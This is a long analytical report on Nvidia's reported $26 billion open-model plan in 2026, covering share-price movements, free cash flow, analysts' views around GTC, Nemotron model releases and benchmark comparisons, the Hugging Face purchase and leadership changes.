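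If Nvidia stopped releasing open models, researchers could still use the parameters, data and training methods it has already published, although these would soon fall behind newer models. Other American companies are also becoming more active in open models. In December 2026, after Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo, Florian Brand remarked in a discussion with Lambert that everyone in the US seemed to be releasing one. But most of these companies have other businesses to protect and could lose interest too.

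Lambert would prefer an American company to build open models as good as the best closed ones. He agrees with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, that talent is a bigger obstacle than money, because most of the best researchers already work for closed developers or have scattered among start-ups. Nvidia has more than 500 technical staff working on Nemotron, and Lambert judged in November that they had the right ambition but had not yet succeeded.

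## How investors and analysts read the plan before GTC 2026

Nvidia's share price fell 1.5% between WIRED's article on Wednesday 11 March 2026 and the opening of Nvidia's GTC conference the following Monday. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of Nasdaq-listed companies, fell by the same percentage, so the share price gives no sign that the reported $26 billion changed what investors thought Nvidia was worth. Some commentators had strong opinions about the plan, but bank analysts preparing for GTC mostly asked about chips.

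### Share prices from 11 to 16 March

The Nvidia prices below come from Stock Alarm, a site that tracks share prices. On 10 March Nvidia had closed at $184.77.

| Date | Nvidia close | Change | Nasdaq close | Change | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 11 March | $186.03 | +0.7% | 22,716 | +0.1% | Strong results from Oracle |
| Thursday 12 March | $183.14 | −1.6% | 22,312 | −1.8% | Iran war pushes oil back to $100 |
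| Friday 13 March | $180.25 | −1.6% | 22,105 | −0.9% | Oil above $100, higher inflation |
| Monday 16 March | $183.22 | +1.6% | 22,374 | +1.2% | Oil falls, GTC opens |

Wednesday's rise was Nvidia's third in a row, so the rally had begun before WIRED's article. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 3/11/2026* (2026) credits Oracle's profit report with limiting the market's losses that day. Oracle rents out Nvidia GPUs, so its good results probably helped Nvidia too. Nvidia also released Nemotron 3 Super the same day, and investors were discussing its investment in Nebius, a neocloud. Nobody could separate the article's effect on Nvidia's $1.26 rise from the effects of these other events.

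Nvidia's stock did slightly better than the market on Thursday, though it should have done worse if investors had read the article on Wednesday evening and disliked it. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/12/2026* (2026) attributes the day's worldwide losses to the war with Iran and the price of oil.

Friday was the only day Nvidia clearly did worse than the Nasdaq. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/13/2026* (2026) again attributes the market's fall to oil, and mentions a rise in an inflation measure that the Federal Reserve follows closely. International Business Times Australia (2026) linked Nvidia's fall to investors preparing for GTC. Investors may have been reacting late to WIRED's report, but two days is a long delay for a stock that trades about 150 million shares a day.

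Trading was also quiet. On each day from Wednesday to Friday, fewer Nvidia shares changed hands than on any earlier day in March. Important news about a company usually increases trading in its shares.

On 26 February, the day after Nvidia reported record revenue, investors traded 361 million of its shares and the price fell 5.5%. That took about $260 billion off the company's market value, ten times the $26 billion in WIRED's headline. Investors were already nervous about Nvidia's largest customers. *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) describes analysts pressing Jensen Huang on whether the big cloud companies could keep up capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year. Huang answered that "compute is revenues", meaning that these companies could not grow without more computing.

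### What was new to investors

The $26 billion cloud commitment had been public since November 2025, so if WIRED's figure came from it, the article reported no new financial commitment. The new information was that Nvidia executives linked the spending to open models and that the company was taking those models more seriously.

An investor who mistook the $26 billion for an additional expense would have overestimated Nvidia's future costs by about $5 billion a year. Even that mistake should have had little effect on the share price. Nvidia has about 24.4 billion shares, so $26 billion comes to $1.06 a share, or 0.6% of the price on 11 March. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes Nvidia would spend all the money at once and get nothing for it. A 0.6% fall would not have stood out, because the price had moved by an average of 1.8% a day, up or down, over the previous 19 trading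 days.

The share price therefore can't show whether investors approved of the spending, but it is better evidence of whether they believed the more dramatic interpretations of the plan. If many had concluded that Nvidia was about to lose OpenAI's business, or that free models would greatly increase its chip sales, they would have changed their forecasts by far more than $26 billion. Nothing in that week's trading suggests they did.

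### The plan and Nvidia's free cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's operations brought in $102.7 billion in cash. The company paid $6.1 billion for property, equipment and intangible assets, which left free cash flow of $96.6 billion, according to its finance chief.

The whole $26 billion equals 27% of Nvidia's free cash flow for fiscal 2026, or a little over three months' worth. The business was growing so fast that the last quarter alone produced $34.9 billion in free cash flow. The cloud payments due in fiscal 2027 were about $6 billion, or 6% of fiscal 2026 free cash flow.

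Even 6% overstates the effect on investors. Cloud rent is an operating cost, so Nvidia's free cash flow of $96.6 billion for fiscal 2026 already excluded that year's rent and would fall only by any increase in rent. Rent also reduces taxable profit. At the 17% to 19% tax rate Nvidia expected for fiscal 2027, $6 billion of rent would cost it about $4.9 billion after tax.

Nvidia spent $40.1 billion buying back its own shares in fiscal 2026, much more than a cloud bill of $6 billion a year. Anyone worried about wasted money had better reason to examine the buybacks.

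### How commentators interpreted the plan

On the investor site Stocktwits, Malik wrote that the plan could bring Nvidia into more direct competition with OpenAI, Google and others for business customers. The November filing is weak evidence of this, since a company can rent computers for research without competing with anyone. Nemotron 3 Super is better evidence because, as Malik points out, Nvidia presented it as ready for businesses to use in their products, whereas earlier Nemotron models had mainly served research and training. That supports the idea of more direct competition, but it would be equally true if Nvidia had spent far less.

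Danny Vena of the investment site The Motley Fool saw the plan as a bet on long-term growth. The payments do extend over several years, with $4 billion due in fiscal 2031 or later. But Nvidia had signed the contracts by October 2025, so it was not deciding in March whether to risk the money. Its filings also contain no forecast of what open models might earn, directly or through chip sales. Vena's case for growth rests on an argument about how Nvidia's business works, which may be right, but the $26 billion adds little support for it.

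Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and runs the payments company Block, reacted on the day WIRED's article was published. "This would be excellent," he said, according to the financial news site Benzinga. He was welcoming more open AI models and did not estimate the value of Nvidia's shares. The filings did not show how much of the money would go to such models.

Small investors seem to have paid the plan little attention. Late on 11 March, Stocktwits, which measures its users' mood from their posts, rated the mood on Nvidia as "bearish" and message volume as low. The mood had been worsening since the start of the previous week, well before the article. Users mentioned Nvidia's new model and the Nebius investment, but according to Malik they were more concerned about the war. One expected a "bloodbath" the next day because of attacks on oil tankers. Nvidia then fell 1.6%, a little less than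 the Nasdaq.

### What bank analysts wanted from GTC

Nvidia's shares had lagged behind those of other chip companies, and the professional analysts who published notes that week wanted to know whether GTC would change that. The points news sites reported from their notes did not include the $26 billion plan or open models.

- Morgan Stanley kept Nvidia as its top choice among chip companies and called the price "a very good entry point". It thought GTC could help settle the debate over whether Nvidia would lose market share to AMD and to chips that customers design themselves, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news.
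- Aaron Rakers and colleagues at Wells Fargo called themselves "NVDA buyers ahead of the event". They calculated that Nvidia had beaten an index of chip stocks by about 30% on average in the three months after past GTCs, Parameter reported.
- Vivek Arya of Bank of America also recommended buying the shares. AllMind AI's *3 Key Things Analysts Are Watching for Nvidia Stock Before GTC 2026*, which appears to be an automated summary, gives the bank's target price as $300. It lists the bank's interests as future GPUs, chips for running models with little delay, networking equipment and a possible processor made with Intel.
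- Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush wanted news of demand from businesses, supplies of parts and the shipping date of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware. Sri (2026), in *Nvidia GTC 2026*, also reports the views of Gene Munster of Deepwater, another investment firm, who expected Nvidia to stress that demand for AI remained strong.

Wells Fargo's average is less useful than it looks. GTC normally happens once a year, so there are few past cases, and in several of those years Nvidia's shares were rising sharply for other reasons.

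These analysts' focus on hardware makes sense. Nvidia had reported $62.3 billion of data centre revenue for its latest quarter, and a 10% change in that revenue would exceed a year of cloud rent. The main financial question about open models was whether they would increase chip sales, and there were no new figures on that.

The conference programme still included models. Nvidia executive Dion Harris said the company would present its strategy for five "layers" of AI: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications (Sri, 2026, *Nvidia Is Gearing Up For The ‘Super Bowl Of AI’ Next Week*).

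### The keynote and the $1 trillion figure

For investors, the main news in Huang's keynote on 16 March was about orders. Huang said that a year earlier Nvidia saw $500 billion of orders for its Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2026, and that it now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027. The $26 billion plan equals 2.6% of $1 trillion.

*Stock Market Update* (2026), a daily report from Briefing.com, notes that Nvidia's shares attracted attention during the speech, but attributes the wider market's rise that day mainly to cheaper oil. All eleven sectors of the S&P 500 gained. Nvidia rose less than the PHLX index of chip stocks, which gained 2.0%, and much less than memory and storage makers such as Micron and Sandisk.

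Nvidia's share price rose as much as 4.8% on Monday but lost about two thirds of that gain before the close, perhaps partly because Huang's $1 trillion figure disappointed investors. They took it as a sign of slower growth than they had expected, because Huang had extended the period by a year, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). Huang replied in a later meeting that the figure covered only Blackwell and Rubin and left out several newer products. If the earlier $500 billion for 2025 and 2026 still held, the new total implied another $500 billion in 2027 alone, so the disappointment reflected investors' high hopes more than weak orders.

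### Open models at GTC

On the day of the keynote, Nvidia (2026) also announced additions to five families of open models. Only one, Nemotron, consists mainly of language models.

| Family | Purpose | Announced on 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Language, speech and AI agents | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Omni and VoiceChat |
| Cosmos | Simulating physical scenes | Cosmos 3, "expected to come soon" |
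| GR00T | Controlling humanoid robots | GR00T N1.7, and a preview of N2 |
| Alpamayo | Self-driving cars | Alpamayo 1.5 |
| BioNeMo | Biology and medicine | Proteina-Complexa, which designs proteins |

Omni combines sound, images and text, so a program can extract information from videos and documents. VoiceChat listens and speaks at the same time. Nvidia also worked with Google DeepMind and two research institutions to add 1.7 million predictions of how proteins fit together to a public database.

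The announcement gives no budget for any of this. It ends with a legal notice that many of the products are still in development and that its statements are not a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". The cloud contracts do require Nvidia to pay, but not to release any particular model.

Nvidia named Cursor, Perplexity, ServiceNow and the security company CrowdStrike among the businesses using Nemotron. Malik expected Nvidia to compete for customers like these. But the announcement does not show how much of their work Nemotron does, or whether any of them stopped paying for a closed model.

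The Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced on the same day, had eight founding members. Five mainly develop their own models: Mistral AI in France, Black Forest Labs in Germany, Sarvam in India, and Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States. The other three, Cursor, LangChain and Perplexity, mainly build products that use models. Nvidia and Mistral would develop the coalition's first model together, and Nvidia planned to base Nemotron 4 on it.

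The membership is mixed evidence that Nvidia planned to compete with its customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members, and a strong free model would give companies such as Cursor an alternative to buying from them. But Nvidia was also sharing its work with smaller developers whose models could compete with Nemotron. That fits a company that wants many chip customers better than one that wants to dominate the model market.

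Huang's remarks that week were consistent with this. According to Constellation Research, he told industry analysts that Nvidia wanted Nemotron to be "near the frontier" but didn't need it to be the best model in the world, and that customers should be able to adapt the models to their own needs. He also predicted that the software industry would combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with open ones, and wished both companies were publicly traded so investors could see how fast they were growing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said he would "absolutely pay" for a version of Anthropic's coding tool that made Nvidia's engineers ten times faster.

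Huang also gave Stratechery a technical reason for working on models, which is that AI needs new designs, and he cited Nemotron 3 as an example. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computing needed to compare each token with all the others grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computing for this step. Nemotron 3 replaces many of the layers that make these comparisons with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead. Huang's reasoning supports the view that Nemotron is research for Nvidia's wider business.

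Constellation Research noted that Nvidia was competing with closed developers that spend heavily on its hardware, but also that the United States needed open models and that Nemotron was "the only game in town". That was a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI had released two open-weight models the previous August.

### The session for financial analysts

Nvidia held a question-and-answer session for investors and financial analysts on 17 March, six days after WIRED's article. It was the obvious chance to ask what the $26 billion was for. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026) covers orders, new chips, the falling cost of running models and the growth of customers other than the large cloud companies, but not the $26 billion. Constellation Research's list of eight points from Huang's meetings with analysts doesn't mention it either. Neither is a full transcript,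 so someone may have brought it up briefly.

The analysts did get an answer about cash, which some had asked for before the conference. Nvidia planned to return 50% of its free cash flow to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, according to Dolphin Research's *NVDA (Analyst Huddle)* (2026). The company had returned $41.1 billion, or 43%, in fiscal 2026. Returning 50% that year would have given shareholders another $7 billion, more than the cloud contracts were due to cost Nvidia in fiscal 2027.

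## The models Nvidia has released since March 2026

Nvidia released two large Nemotron models and several smaller ones between March and October 2026. They run fast and improved quickly, but in Nvidia's own tests they mostly score below Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model that was already out in June. Nemotron 4, which Nvidia hopes will compete with the best open models, was not yet available in early December.

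| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 billion | 12.7 billion | Released |
| June | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | Released |
| 11 August | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 3 billion | Released |
| 15 October | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | Released |
| 15 October | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 9 billion | Released |
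| Mid-December | Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8 billion | – | Announced |
| Early 2027 | Nemotron 4 Super | – | – | Announced |
| Later | Nemotron 4 Ultra and Lightning | – | – | Announced |

### Why Nemotron 3 Super is cheap to run

Nvidia designed Super for agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using other software and reading the results. Each step adds to the text the model has to take into account, so an agent becomes expensive to run if the model slows down as the text grows.

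Super's mix of attention and state-space layers saves memory as well as computing. The attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, have to store some numbers for every earlier token. By the dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Super*, each of them stores 512 numbers per token. But only a few of the model's 88 layers use attention. Many of the others are state-space layers of a type called Mamba-2, whose running summaries have a fixed size:

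attention layer: 512 × number of tokens

Mamba-2 layer: 128 × 64 × 128 ≈ 1.05 million numbers, for a text of any length

An attention layer and a Mamba-2 layer need equal storage at 2,048 tokens. At a million tokens, the longest text Super accepts, the attention layer stores nearly 500 times as much. Using mostly Mamba-2 layers therefore leaves room in a GPU's memory for more agents at once, and each read of the model's parameters serves all of them.

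A summary loses detail, so Nvidia kept some attention layers to let the model look up exact passages. This seems to work, as Super scored 91.6 on a test of finding information in a million tokens, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B.

Each of Super's mixture-of-experts layers has 512 experts and uses 22 of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the GPUs still have to read the experts' parameters from memory and send data to one another. To reduce the amount they read and send, Nvidia compresses each token's data from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before it reaches the experts. This lets Nvidia run four times as many experts with about the same computing resources, which makes the model more accurate.

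Super also has a small extra block that predicts the next seven tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. In Nvidia's tests, each pass confirmed 3.45 tokens on average.

Nvidia measured Super at up to 2.2 times the speed of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and up to 7.5 times that of Qwen3.5-122B on tasks with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output. The Qwen figure probably exaggerates the benefit of Super's design, because Nvidia ran Qwen in a 16-bit number format. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the four-bit version of Super's successor is 2.43 times as fast as the 16-bit version, so the number format alone could explain much of the gap. That successor was 2.34 times as fast as the same Qwen model on a different workload.

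Speed lowers an agent's costs only if the model also succeeds often enough:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Super fixed 60.5% of the software bugs in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, and Qwen3.5-122B fixed 66.4%. If an attempt with Super cost half as much, each fixed bug would still cost about 45% less. The saving would disappear if Super needed twice as many tokens per attempt, and shrink if people had to spend time finding its failures.

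### Nemotron 3 Super's results and size

Launch coverage reported that Super scored 37 on an independent index that combines several benchmarks, a modest lead over the 33 scored by gpt-oss, which was already seven months old. In Nvidia's own tests, Super was far better at fixing bugs (60.5% against 41.9%), but gpt-oss was better at competitive programming and led by 16 points on a test of chat quality.

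Qwen3.5-122B was a tougher comparison because it was newer and about the same size as Super. It scored higher in 18 of the 25 tests for which Nvidia reports results for both models. Nvidia acknowledges that Super was "lagging behind" Qwen slightly in reasoning. So in March Nvidia had one of the best American open-weight models, but not the best open-weight model of its size.

Some coverage gave Super 128 billion parameters instead of 120 billion. The exact count in the technical report is 120.6 billion, which Nvidia rounds to 120 billion in the model's name. If the official count leaves out the block that drafts tokens ahead, that may account for part of the difference. But by the published dimensions, the experts in one such block have about 2.8 billion parameters, so even two blocks would bring the total to only about 126 billion. The 128 billion figure is most likely a mistake. The discrepancy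 doesn't affect the running cost, which depends mainly on the 12.7 billion active parameters.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra against Chinese models

Ultra has the same basic design as Super, but it has 108 layers and more than four times as many parameters. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia reports that the model matches the accuracy of other leading open models and produces text up to about six times as fast, though the evidence for the speed is better than for the accuracy.

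On long outputs, Nvidia measured Ultra at 5.9 times the speed of Z.ai's GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of the largest Qwen3.5. Ultra has more active parameters than any of them, so its advantage has to come from other parts of the design, such as its smaller memory needs for long texts. Software may also explain part of the advantage, because Nvidia ran Ultra on its own TensorRT-LLM and the other models on vLLM, a widely used open-source alternative.

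Nvidia tested Ultra against six open models. Kimi K2.6 beat it in 25 of the 32 tests that both completed, and the two tied in one. Ultra came last of the seven models at fixing software bugs, both in the standard benchmark and in a version with several programming languages. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which has only 13 billion active parameters, fixed 73.5% of the bugs in the standard benchmark, against Ultra's 70.7%.

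Ultra did best at following precise instructions and at not making things up. On a test of factual knowledge, it scored highest for avoiding false answers, at 78.7, while three of the other models scored below 10. It also answered fewer questions correctly than most of the other models, so it seems to have done well partly by declining to answer. That may be a good tradeoff for a company that wants a model to handle customer requests.

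Two of the benchmarks are especially useful because Nvidia ran them only once, after finishing Ultra, so its engineers couldn't have tuned the model for them. On the first, which tests coding agents, Ultra scored 90.0 and the best model scored 91.3. On the second, which tests professional research, Ultra tied with Kimi K2.6 at 56.0. These results support Nvidia's claim that Ultra is competitive as an agent, but they don't show that it leads.

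With enough computing power, Ultra can also solve very hard maths problems. Nvidia's engineers had it write 128 proofs for each problem, then check and improve them over several rounds. Ordinary users would rarely pay for so many attempts. Human graders gave the final proofs 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 116 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

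Nvidia compares Super and Ultra only with other open models, so its tests don't show how far they trail closed ones.

### Nemotron 3.5

Nvidia updated its smaller models next. It unveiled Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 11 August, as Rooprai reports, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 15 October. The new Super is called VL, for "vision-language", because it can work with images and video as well as text.

| Nvidia's test results (%) | 3 Super (March) | 3 Ultra (June) | 3.5 Super (October) | Kimi K2.6 |
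|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 60.5 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 75.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 79.2 | 87.0 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 18.3 | 26.7 | 31.8 | 34.8 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 58.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 72.6 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| Knowledge in several languages (MMLU-ProX) | 79.4 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

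Nvidia changed some of its testing software between reports, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, Nemotron 3.5 Super matches or beats Ultra on the first four tests with less than a quarter of the active parameters. It also beat Ultra on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering, with a score of 51.8%. But it got worse at following instructions and working in several languages, and Kimi K2.6 still leads it on all six tests.

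Nvidia got these gains partly by training the new Super to imitate Ultra, and the new Lightning to imitate the old Super. Ultra was therefore useful to Nvidia even if few customers run it. The engineers then trained the new Super on whole software projects, including their bug reports and change histories. In one setup, this raised its score on SWE-Bench Verified from 48.4% to 61.8%. It also made the model worse at finding information in very long texts, but the engineers restored most of that ability with a short extra stage of training.

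Extra training also raised Super's scores on Indian-language tests by 5 to 10 percentage points. Nvidia produced 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents. It compared several models and chose Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to translate into the twelve main languages. Translating the English text into those languages would take about 455,000 GPU-hours at the efficiency Nvidia reports, or about $1.3 million at the central price used earlier. Super's extra training included only about 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, so most of the collection is for other developers.

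*Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the new Super produces text nearly five times as fast as other models in its class. The technical report gives much smaller speedups over two Qwen models, at 1.9 and 2.3 times. Nvidia may have been comparing Super with slower models, but a company choosing between Super and a Qwen model should expect a speedup closer to double.

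Nvidia launched Bolt, a model for ordinary workstations and PCs, the same day. Bolt stores its 74 billion parameters in about two bits each, so they take up roughly 18.5 gigabytes and fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Dotson adds that Nvidia planned to release a smaller Bolt later in October for cars, household devices and wearables.

### What Nvidia published with the models

In its December 2025 paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, Nvidia promised to release the models' parameters, its training software and recipes, and all the data it had the right to redistribute. It has largely done so. For both Super and Ultra, it published the finished model in several number formats and the base model from before the later training stages, which developers need if they want to do that training themselves. Nvidia also published a separate model that it used to judge answers during reinforcement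 learning.

The data released with Ultra includes 173 billion tokens of recent computer code and a collection of legal texts. In an experiment on the small Nano model, adding the legal texts raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Nvidia has also released most of the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Other developers can copy most of the process, but they can't rebuild the models exactly because Nvidia doesn't have the right to share all of the training data.

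By the end of Super's pretraining, about 7% of its parameters were no longer being adjusted. Nvidia's engineers traced this partly to the four-bit NVFP4 format, which rounds very small adjustments down to zero. Such details may be more useful than another set of test scores to a developer deciding whether to train in four bits.

### Nemotron 4

Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 at a GTC event in Washington on 1 December 2026. The first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026) reports that Ultra, for the hardest tasks, and Lightning, for routine, low-cost ones, will follow.

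No Nemotron 4 model was available to download when Nvidia made the announcement, although some coverage suggests otherwise. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) describes Nvidia as "launching" Nemotron 4, and the headline of 杨's article also presents it as a release. The text of 杨's article, however, gives early 2027 as the release date, as does 自由時報's *輝達發表新一代AI模型Nemotron 4 推論吞吐量最高達5倍、明年初登場* (2026).

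Rooprai reports that employees working on Nemotron 4 told The Information in August that the trillion-parameter version could be ready as early as late autumn. By 1 December Nvidia had announced only the order of release, beginning with Super rather than the largest model. 杨 gives no parameter counts for any of the three models. Nvidia hasn't missed a public date, since the employees gave only an early estimate, but the trillion-parameter model is unlikely to appear before 2027.

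The announcement also stresses efficiency more than size. Nvidia wrote that Super would generate tokens five times as fast with "frontier accuracy". Yang puts the speed at "up to" five times as fast in tests of programming, maths and several languages, but doesn't name the model Nvidia compared it with. After the similar claim about Nemotron 3.5, waiting for independent tests would be sensible.

Nvidia has a good record of delivering models on time. It released Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra by June, as promised. Nvidia also released the smallest Nemotron 3 model when it announced the family, but it didn't do the same with Nemotron 4. The closest equivalent is Nemotron 3.5 Decision, due in mid-December, which makes quick choices for agents, such as whether a customer's request needs a larger model or a person.

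Nvidia announced models for other fields on the same day, including GR00T 2 for robots, Alpamayo 2 Edge for industrial vehicles and CodonFM 5B for biology. They matter when judging the spending because Nvidia uses its rented computers for more than Nemotron.

### How widely people use the models

Nvidia's releases are much better documented than who uses them. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 500 Nvidia models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, and calls Nvidia the site's largest contributor. But Nvidia often publishes one model in several versions. For Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning alone, it lists nine downloads, including small add-ons that speed up the main models.

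ByteByteGo reports 100 million downloads for the Nemotron family, which is better evidence of interest, but the total includes older models and is not broken down by version. Automated systems may also download the same model many times. A count of the tokens that people generate with Nemotron would be more informative, but Nvidia has not published one.

Nvidia has named more companies since its March list of Nemotron users. In December it added DoorDash, Expedia and PayPal, but as users of Kumo, a set of models and tools that make predictions from tables of data and can help detect fraud. According to 杨, Databricks and the security companies ReversingLabs and Veracode are among those helping to develop Nemotron 4, along with some members of the original Nemotron Coalition. Their involvement shows that they expect something useful from the new model, but it is weak evidence that they use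 Nemotron heavily now.

### The Hugging Face agreement

On 3 September 2026 Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The exact figure is probably a joke, since 129303 is the character code for the hugging-face emoji. The price is almost exactly half of the reported $26 billion, but the purchase is separate from the cloud contracts.

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models, including those of Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Nvidia would own the site where most developers find and download open models, and it could gain by making its own models easier to find or by favouring software for its own chips. Huang promised that it would do neither, writing that Hugging Face will continue to support models from every developer and chips from every manufacturer, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use it. The announcement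 doesn't mention any outside body that would enforce these promises.

In the announcement, Nvidia offers Hugging Face help with reliability, safety and model testing, but gives no new plans for Nemotron and no closing date for the purchase. The most direct effect on Nvidia's open models may be to give Nvidia another reason to keep supporting them. After paying almost $13 billion for a site full of open models, Nvidia would lose out if developers stopped making them.

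### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November, and Nvidia appointed Harvey Jones as the board's first chair. *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* (Revell, 2026) and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) both link the resignation to reports about Huang's personal relationships rather than to any disagreement over strategy.

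Jones said the board expected Nvidia's "product roadmap to continue without interruption". The announcement did not mention open models. When Nvidia reported its results five days later, Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts it was "business as usual" and raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Jones insisted on the same call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Olson discussed his return in a column a week later.

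There is no public evidence that these changes affected Nvidia's open models. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 less than three weeks after the resignation, and a family of models takes much longer to develop. The changes could have delayed Nemotron 4, but Nvidia had given no earlier release date to compare with early 2027.
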